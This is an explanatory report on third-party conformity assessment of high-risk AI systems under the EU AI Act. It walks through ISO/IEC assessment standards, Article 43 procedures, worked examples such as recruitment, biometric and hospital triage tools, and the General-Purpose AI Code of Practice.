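# Third-party conformity assessment of general-purpose AI in high-risk uses, and the standards it needs

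## What is conformity assessment, and what makes it third-party?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that something meets written requirements. Lifts, toys and pacemakers all go through some form of it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, will soon require it for high-risk AI systems too, including those that run on general-purpose models such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. The Act's drafters took the method from product safety law, so the vocabulary comes from factories and test laboratories.

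Most of the definitions are in ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that sets the field's terminology. The object of an assessment may be a product, process, data set, design, claim, person or organisation. The requirements it is assessed against may be detailed or general. An assessor who shows that a product fails to meet them has still carried out a conformity assessment.

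### Who does the checking

A company that makes bicycle helmets might drop a few in its own workshop and record the shock that reaches a dummy head. This is first-party assessment, because the provider of the object checks it. A bike-hire firm might repeat the test on a batch before buying 3,000 helmets. This is second-party assessment, because the firm has a user's interest in the helmets. Assessment is third-party when the person or organisation doing it is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

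Whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on who controls the work. A consultant from another company does first-party work if the helmet maker hires and directs them. ISO/IEC count consumer groups and regulators who enforce product law as second parties, because they represent users. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that no manufacturer owns may still not be impartial if it hopes for more orders from the manufacturer whose product it is testing.

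A technical standard normally does not specify who should check conformity. ISO instructs its drafting committees to write standards that a manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body could each apply, without favoring any of them. The helmet standard therefore describes the drop test, and the law or the purchase contract specifies who must perform it.

### What the checker does

Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory drops a helmet and measures the peak shock. Inspection means examining an item and judging whether it meets the requirements. If a requirement is general, such as that the straps be comfortable, the inspector may need to use professional judgement. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it against requirements fixed in advance. An auditor at a helmet factory might read the records for each batch of foam and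 ask what happened to the batches that failed.

Claims have their own forms of assessment, called verification and validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, for instance that the helmet passed 200 drops last year. Validation confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible.

Somebody then has to review the findings, decide whether they suffice, and issue a statement. The statement is called a declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if an independent body does. The independent body can later suspend or withdraw its statement, and it may repeat its checks at intervals (called surveillance) to keep the statement valid. The statement conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC note that it gives no legal guarantee by itself.

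Buyers easily confuse test reports, product certificates and management system certificates. A test report covers only the helmets the laboratory tested. Whether later helmets are as good depends on how the samples were chosen and whether the factory keeps making helmets the same way. To certify the product, a certifier uses the test results, often with an inspection or a factory audit, and states that this type of helmet meets the helmet standard. A management system certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for areas such as design, purchasing and complaints, and that it follows them. A company can hold one and still sell a poor helmet if it follows its procedures but the design is bad.

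Each kind of work has its own standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, and these standards bind the assessor, while the helmet standard binds the manufacturer. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment of AI by the two main European standards organisations, covers the following:

| Standard | Whom it binds | Work it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories | Testing samples |
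| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining and judging items |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Verification and validation bodies | Confirming claims |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Certifying products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management system certifiers | Auditing and certifying how an organisation works |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Confirming that the other bodies are competent |

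The last row shows who checks the assessment bodies. Accreditation is formal confirmation, given in Europe by a national accreditation body, that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A laboratory accredited only to drop-test helmets is not accredited to examine software. ISO itself does not accredit or certify anyone, although people speak of "ISO-certified" companies. *Conformity assessment*, ISO's introductory web page, directs companies to outside certification bodies.

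CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard, as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. A certificate for the AI company's management system would not establish that a particular AI system meets the requirements.

### The European route to a CE mark

EU product laws share a template, the New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008. The law firm CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* (2025) describes it as governing CE marking, conformity assessment and harmonised technical rules. For the helmet it works like this:

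1. The law sets essential requirements. The helmet must protect the wearer's head in a fall, but the legislators give no drop height and no thickness of foam.
2. A harmonised standard supplies the detail. At the European Commission's request, the European standards organisations write down the test, the equipment and the pass mark.
3. The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure that the law prescribes for that kind of product, with or without an outside body.
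4. The manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

The CE mark therefore rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, which is a first-party statement even when an outside body took part in the third step. Many goods that carry the mark have been assessed only by their manufacturer.

Harmonised standards matter because they can give rise to a legal presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that this presumption arises only once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a cited standard can claim to meet the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to justify it in detail. The presumption shifts the burden of proof but does not change the duty to comply. Its scope depends on the standard's Z annex, which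 maps clauses of the standard to provisions of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise this mapping, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague one weakens the presumption and leads to more litigation.

In some sectors, the presumption also determines whether an outside body must take part in the assessment. According to CEN-CENELEC, a maker of radio equipment may assess it alone if they apply harmonised standards, but must otherwise bring in a notified body, which is an assessment body that a member state has designated for work under EU law.

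The procedures for the third step come from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Under module A the manufacturer does everything. Under module B a notified body examines the technical design or a specimen and certifies the type, and a further module then governs production. Under module H the notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system, and H1 adds a closer examination of the design. Legislators chose among the modules for protective equipment, for example, according to risk. The lowest-risk category uses module A. For the middle category, which includes cycle helmets, a notified body certifies the type and the manufacturer then makes sure that production matches it. For the highest category the notified body also checks products at random intervals or assesses the quality system for production.

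CEN-CENELEC reads the AI Act's own procedures as corresponding to modules A and H1. Under module A, the provider relies on internal control. Under module H1, a notified body examines both the quality system and the technical documentation. There is a precedent for relying on the quality system in medical devices. Under the older medical device directives, notified bodies expected software manufacturers to use module H or H1, even where the law allowed product checks. They reasoned that software can't be tested exhaustively, so only an assessment of how a company develops it and monitors it after sale gives enough assurance. Newer regulations dropped the expectation, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no maker of software devices that has chosen product checks. The notified bodies' reasoning applies at least as strongly to a language model, which accepts any text as input.

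The framework may change before the AI rules apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that groups reviews of the framework, the standardisation law and the market surveillance law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new standardisation rules that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The rules would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

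### Models, systems and high-risk systems

Unlike a helmet, which is one thing with one maker, AI products tend to come in layers, and the AI Act treats the layers differently. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. An AI system is the finished application that people use. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) quotes the legal definition, the core of which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

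Suppose a small software company wants to sell a recruitment tool. It rents access to a large language model from the model's developer, writes instructions for comparing a CV with a job description, and connects the model to a database of applications. It adds a screen that shows recruiters the ranked candidates, and sells the result under its own name. The model is now one component of a system. In the Act's terms, the software company is the system's provider, and an employer who uses it is the deployer. The model's developer supplies the provider and may never learn that its model ranks job applicants.

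This tool is a high-risk AI system because its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from that list. AI can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product laws, if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one and the product law requires third-party assessment. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer could qualify this way as a medical device. A recipe app built on the same language model as this tool would fall under neither annex.

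Legislators attached the heaviest duties to the use of AI because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so nobody can set a meaningful pass mark for a component without knowing where it will be used. The Act therefore confines its conformity assessment to high-risk systems. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, summarizes the difference by saying that the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities.

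For a high-risk system, the assessment has to show that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Serban and colleagues list them: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are general. For a helmet, a harmonised standard would turn requirements like these into a drop height and a pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without such standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare evidence between cases. The AI standards are late, and by October 2026 only one of those the Commission had requested, on quality management, had been published.

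### When the high-risk rules apply

That delay led the EU to postpone the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment of 8 July 2026, cites in its recitals the late standards and the member states' delay in setting up their governance and conformity assessment frameworks. Under the amended Article 113, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I.

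The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. If the software company launched its recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027, it could keep selling the tool without a conformity assessment until it significantly changed the design.

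## When must a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model be assessed by a third party?

Under the AI Act, the only high-risk systems that can need third-party assessment are biometric systems and AI in products whose own safety law requires it. In the other seven areas of Annex III, which include employment, education and policing, providers assess their own systems. Building on a general-purpose model does not change the procedure, which depends on the system's purpose and any product it is part of. A recruitment tool would follow the same procedure if its maker had trained a small model from scratch.

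### Working out the procedure

A company can determine its procedure from Articles 6, 25 and 43, in the version that took effect with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

1. Is the company the provider? It is if it developed the system, or had it developed, and markets it under its own name. Under Article 25(1) it also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.
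2. Does the system belong to a regulated product? Under Article 6(1) it is high-risk if it is a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires third-party assessment of the product.
3. Does Annex III list the use? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless an exemption in Article 6(3) applies.
4. Which procedure does Article 43 prescribe? Products in Section A of Annex I follow their own product law. Biometric systems go to a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Providers of all other Annex III systems use internal control.

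A company can become a provider without meaning to. If an employer gives its staff a general chatbot for writing emails, and the personnel department then sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the chatbot's maker must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so developers of general chatbots have a strong reason to say this in their terms.

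When a company supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The July 2026 amendment reduced the number of products subject to the Act's procedures. Software that only assists users, saves effort or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where Article 43 does not apply. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law will therefore govern a factory robot that takes spoken orders through a language model.

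The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds for exempting an Annex III system. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. These grounds don't apply to systems that profile people. The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, documents its reasons before launch and registers the system.

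Whether a system built on a language model is high-risk can depend on a small difference in its use. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of worked examples, a chatbot that gives a benefits officer facts about an applicant, such as their age, is exempt, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies is high-risk. Both could run on the same model with the same chat window, and nothing would stop the officer from typing a legal question into the exempt one.

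The examples come from draft guidelines. The Act required the Commission to publish final ones by 2 February 2026, but the law firm Gowling WLG reported that consultation on the draft was open until 23 June. In September the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to a draft. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

### A recruitment tool

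The recruitment tool evaluates people's skills and work history to rank them. This is profiling, so its maker cannot claim an exemption, and the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for every system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including this one.

Annex VI, reproduced online in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, describes this procedure. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after launch match the documentation. Then it signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

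Annex VI does not require the company to separate the people who built the tool from the people who assess it. In a company with ten employees, the same two engineers may do both. The company can hire an outside auditor if a customer insists, but the Act gives the auditor's certificate no special status.

### A biometric system built on another company's model

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells call centres software that analyses callers' voices and flags those who sound distressed. The company rents another developer's large model, which accepts sound as well as text, and sends it the audio. The software analyses only the callers because the Act bans emotion recognition of employees at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

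Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil liberties organisation's extract from the Act, lists three kinds of system under biometrics: remote identification, such as finding a face in a crowd; sorting people by sensitive attributes inferred from their bodies or behaviour; and emotion recognition. Software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks, does not count as remote identification. The call-centre software infers emotion from voices, so it belongs on the list.

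Its maker may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. The maker must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied available common specifications. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the maker needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

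With the standards available in late 2026, the call-centre company would need a notified body to assess its system, because the only standard published so far covers quality management and not the requirements for the system itself. If the missing standards are published before the rules start in December 2027, the company could apply them and assess itself. The duty to use a third party is therefore partly a stopgap, though it may last longer for companies that rent their model. A data governance standard is likely to include requirements on training data, and a company that has never seen its model's training data will struggle to show that it has applied the standard in full.

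If the provider intends a biometric system for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, that authority is normally the national data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

### What the notified body does

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. For the call-centre software it would go like this:

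1. The company applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it has not applied to another. It lists the AI systems that its quality management system covers and hands over the technical documentation for each.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17, and gives its reasons.
3. The company applies for assessment of the technical documentation of the particular system it wants to sell.
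4. The notified body examines this documentation. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. It may demand further evidence or tests, and if the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the notified body may make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters (the numbers that training has set).
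6. The notified body issues a certificate, with any conditions, or refuses one and explains why.
7. The notified body audits the quality management system periodically. It may visit the premises where the company develops and tests its software, and may test the certified system again.

The company must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to issue a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

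The drafters evidently assumed that the provider trains its own model. The call-centre company can't hand over parameters or training data that it doesn't hold, which raises the separate question of what an assessor can do without them. Annex VII also requires a provider whose system fails because of its training data to retrain the system before applying again. This looks harsh for a company that rents its model, because it can only switch to another model or ask the developer to retrain the current one.

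### The same system from the model's developer

If the developer of the model also sells the call-centre software, the requirements and the choice of procedures stay the same. However, the July 2026 amendment made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for the third-party assessment in this case (Article 75(1e)).

The European Commission's *Article 75* obliges the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office will not normally do it. The developer applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. If the notified body does the work badly, the Commission may withdraw the task with immediate effect. The wording suggests that the Commission would choose the notified body for the developer, whereas a small company chooses its own. That would remove one reason for an assessor to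 be lenient, since the developer could not take its business elsewhere, although it would still pay for the assessment.

Very few systems will reach this procedure. Article 75(1) gives the AI Office authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Of these, the Office's assessment role covers only high-risk systems that need a third party under Article 43, which means biometric systems and regulated products. Article 75(1) excludes systems related to Annex I products, so only biometric systems remain. It also excludes systems that police forces, border authorities and, for their financial services, financial institutions provide themselves. Finally, a developer that fully applies harmonised standards can choose internal control, in which case there is no third-party assessment for the AI Office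 to oversee.

The remaining case is a model developer that sells remote identification, biometric sorting or emotion recognition built on its own model, and either has not fully applied harmonised standards or prefers a notified body. If the same developer sold a recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool once it was on the market, but nobody outside the company would assess it before then.

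The AI Office is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). This applies whoever provides the underlying model, and even if the system contains no general-purpose model. The exclusion for regulated products doesn't apply to platforms, so, read literally, the rules would put a medical device built into a search engine under the AI Office. Most candidates for third-party assessment will again be biometric systems.

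Under Article 43(1), the market surveillance authority acts as notified body for a biometric system meant for police use. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible when the same developer made both the model and the system, and it must entrust the assessment to a designated notified body. Neither article settles which rule prevails when both apply.

### A hospital triage assistant

A medical software company sells an assistant to hospital emergency departments. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet and answer follow-up questions generated by a language model rented from another company. The assistant combines the answers with pulse, temperature and blood pressure, then suggests to the nurse how urgent the case is and what might be wrong.

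The assistant is high-risk on two grounds. First, it is a medical device, because its maker intends it to inform diagnosis and treatment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software for that purpose falls into a class that requires a notified body, so both conditions of Article 6(1) hold. Second, Annex III applies, because its point 5(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

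The Annex III listing alone would lead to internal control. But under the amended Article 43(3), a provider whose system falls under both annexes follows the product law's procedure. A medical device notified body will therefore assess the assistant and check it against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The amendment also added an assessment of the quality management system under the AI Act, with periodic audits. It kept the notified body's rights to data, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the model. Bodies already notified for medical devices may do this work if they have shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

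The legislators left the start date less clear. The assistant falls under both annexes, whose rules start eight months apart, so a cautious provider would work to the earlier date, in December 2027.

The company could avoid the notified body by removing the suggested diagnosis from the assistant and describing the product as a queueing aid, although the software would still influence who waits. In its draft examples, the European Commission treats emergency department software that prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnosis as high-risk under Annex III, and it treats a chatbot that sorts mental health emergencies by urgency the same way. If such software is not a medical device, its provider uses internal control. Medical device authorities may well reject the company's description, since it is hard to see how software could rank emergency patients by urgency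 without some clinical assessment. But the provider is the first to describe the purpose, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The rules for medical devices could also change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B of Annex I, where machinery now is, but the July 2026 amendment left them in Section A. A move to Section B would take the assistant out of Article 43, and its assessor would check only the AI requirements that had been written into medical device law. Even if medical devices stay in Section A, the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where it specifies that product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this is the case.

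### When harmonised standards replace the notified body

A product can count as requiring third-party assessment even if its manufacturer is free to avoid one. Suppose a talking doll runs on a language model, and a malfunction could endanger a child. Under EU toy law, a notified body must examine the doll unless the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. According to a recital to the amendment, the doll's AI can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), and this classification does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

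The manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A doll that met every toy standard would still need assessment by a notified body if no standard or common specification covered human oversight, for example.

The reasoning, which comes from ordinary product law, is that an outside assessor has little left to judge if a standard fixes the test and the pass mark. This is convincing for a helmet, where anyone with the right equipment should measure the same shock. It is less convincing for a standard that requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, because two honest assessors could disagree about whether the provider has done so. The triage assistant's maker does not have that option anyway, because under medical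 device law the class of the device determines whether a notified body is needed.

### What the assessment leaves out

Article 3(20) of the AI Act limits conformity assessment to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Annexes VI and VII add the provider's quality management system, which comes under Section 3.

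Article 50 lies outside this definition. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. A notified body examining the triage assistant must check the instructions the hospital receives, because transparency towards deployers is a Section 2 requirement. The AI Act does not require the notified body to check whether patients are told that software is asking the questions.

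Conformity assessment doesn't cover the duties of model developers either. These include documenting the model, informing the companies that build on it and, for the most capable models, evaluating and reducing systemic risks. The AI Office supervises these duties, but no notified body certifies the model before it goes on the market. The company behind the triage assistant could therefore hold a valid certificate for the system even though the model, its most important component, has never had its own conformity assessment.

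### Should more systems need a third party?

Advocates of wider mandatory assessment can point to an inconsistency in Article 43. If no harmonised standard exists, the maker of a biometric system must go to a notified body, presumably because providers have no agreed way to check their own compliance. The maker of a recruitment tool also lacks a harmonised standard but assesses its own system. A faulty recruitment tool can keep someone out of work, which is arguably worse than a call centre's biometric system misreading their mood.

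Employers choose recruitment tools, while the applicants they screen out have no say in the choice and rarely learn why they ranked low. Market pressure therefore does little to correct a provider that assesses itself generously. The provider also defines the system's intended purpose and decides whether an exemption applies, so one self-serving judgement early on can let it avoid assessment altogether.

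Defenders of internal control reply that experts who can do these assessments are scarce. National frameworks for third-party assessment are already late, and if providers in seven more areas needed it, makers of medical devices and biometric systems would wait longer for the same experts. Assessment also costs money, and a provider has to repeat it whenever it substantially modifies its system. This expense is hardest on small companies, and large model developers could absorb it much more easily than their smaller competitors.

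A system assessed only through internal control can still be examined after it goes on sale. According to the European Commission, market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and data sets and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code. But an authority has to choose which systems to examine. Rejected applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them unfairly won't complain, so the authority may have no reason to examine that tool.

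Limited capacity for third-party assessment is a good reason to extend it slowly, but it does not show that self-assessment works. Cost is a stronger objection to third-party assessment, particularly for tools whose errors a person can easily notice and reverse. Nobody can yet measure how well internal control under the Act prevents harm, because no provider has to use it before December 2027.

Article 43(6) of the Act already lets the Commission gradually extend the Annex VII procedure to other Annex III systems without a new law. The Commission must consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can impose only parts of the procedure. For instance, it could require a notified body to examine the technical documentation of non-clinical triage software, and leave the quality management system to the provider. The European Parliament and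 the Council would have three months, extendable by another three, to object to an extension.

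## How do the rules for general-purpose models differ from the rules for products?

A high-risk AI system has to pass a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it. A general-purpose model does not, and the rules for it differ in most other respects too:

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | The finished system and the provider's quality management system | The developer's documentation and, for the most capable models, the model's risks |
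| Purpose | The intended purpose that the provider states | No single purpose |
| Timing | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | For the most capable models, before release and throughout the model's life |
| Assessor | The provider or a notified body, depending on Article 43 | The developer, often with external evaluators; the AI Office can check |
| Evidence | Technical documentation and tests; for a notified body, also data sets and, as a last resort, the model | Technical documentation, evaluation results and a report to the AI Office |
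| Certificate or mark | EU declaration of conformity and CE mark, plus a certificate if a notified body took part | None |
| Standards | Harmonised standards, most of them still missing | A voluntary code of practice, because no harmonised standard exists |

### Why the intended purpose matters

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an early analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how manufacturers usually assess risk. Manufacturers list the ways a product could cause harm, grade each by severity and likelihood, and plot the grades on a matrix. A policy fixed in advance determines which combinations of severity and likelihood are acceptable. Manufacturers must eliminate or reduce the other risks, and justify any risk that remains by the product's benefits.

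Both grades depend on how the model is used. Suppose a language model misreads one message in 500. In the hospital triage assistant, an error might make a patient with chest pain wait too long, while in a recipe app it might give somebody too much salt.

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose or a very broad one. OpenAI trained GPT-4, for example, to predict the next word in a text. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that discussions of such models therefore concentrate on hazards that matter in most applications, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data. This leaves the companies that build on the model to address many of the hazards specific to their own applications.

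Narrow AI systems were easier to assess. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices got CE marks in Europe, more than half of them for radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, regulators could judge them because they understood the data, inputs and outputs well enough. Assessors know that a program that looks for tumours in chest scans will receive chest scans, but they can't predict everything patients might type into the triage assistant.

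### What the law requires of model developers

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to developers of all general-purpose models. *EU AI Act*, an online summary of these provisions, lists four duties:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- comply with copyright rules;
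- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. Most of the duties are to provide information, and none sets a minimum level of accuracy or safety for the model.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the systems built on the model. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, according to the text reproduced by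 the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The triage assistant could therefore run on a smaller model, whose developer would have no duty under Article 55 to assess or reduce the model's risks. The assistant's provider would have to find the model's weaknesses by testing the assistant.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 contain little detail on how to comply. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright explain how to comply with Article 53. The safety and security chapter does the same for Article 55 and applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

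The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out the following process:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
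2. It evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, adding a safety margin.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then repeats the assessment.
5. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions this would no longer hold.

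In the third step, the developer sets its own pass mark. It must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and say which safeguards each level would need. The developer must explain its choices to the AI Office, which can challenge the explanation but has no agreed pass mark to hold the developer to.

The process is also a poor guide to how the model will perform in a particular product. Developers have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public health and non-discrimination, but a developer could follow the chapter carefully without testing whether its model recognises the symptoms of a heart attack.

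#### Independent external evaluators

Developers who follow the safety chapter must use independent external evaluators as well as test the model themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The chapter does not require them to be accredited.

The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators may also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a test of the public version may show only that the model refuses to answer.

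A developer does not need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to the same risk. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A small follow-up model is more likely to qualify than a new flagship. The second is when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

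After release, the developer must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the first exemption applies. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The developer chooses the evaluators and makes the final decision on release. Its Model Report has to include any available reports from the evaluators and explain whether their findings influenced that decision. They cannot veto a release, whereas a notified body can refuse a certificate. The news site The Decoder reported that the first draft of the code named the AI Office as one possible tester before deployment.

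### Why signing the code is not certification

A company signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI by emailing a completed form to the European Commission. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

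The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, but they have not certified the companies that signed it. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, though they still have to do what the code describes. The safety chapter states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

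The code also lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard. Under Article 53(4), as reproduced by the European Commission, developers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. *Article 55* contains the same rule for models with systemic risk. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

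Parts of the code would be hard to certify against even if someone offered certification. The safety chapter requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk, including oversight and assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published a legal analysis of this requirement, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Its detailed checklist gives developers and anyone who checks them something more definite to work with.

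A model developer's signature is useful to the maker of the recruitment tool mainly as a sign that certain documents should exist. It is not evidence that an independent person has found the model fit for ranking job applicants.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The duties of model developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

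The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The maker of the triage assistant could use the last of these channels if its supplier withheld information about the model.

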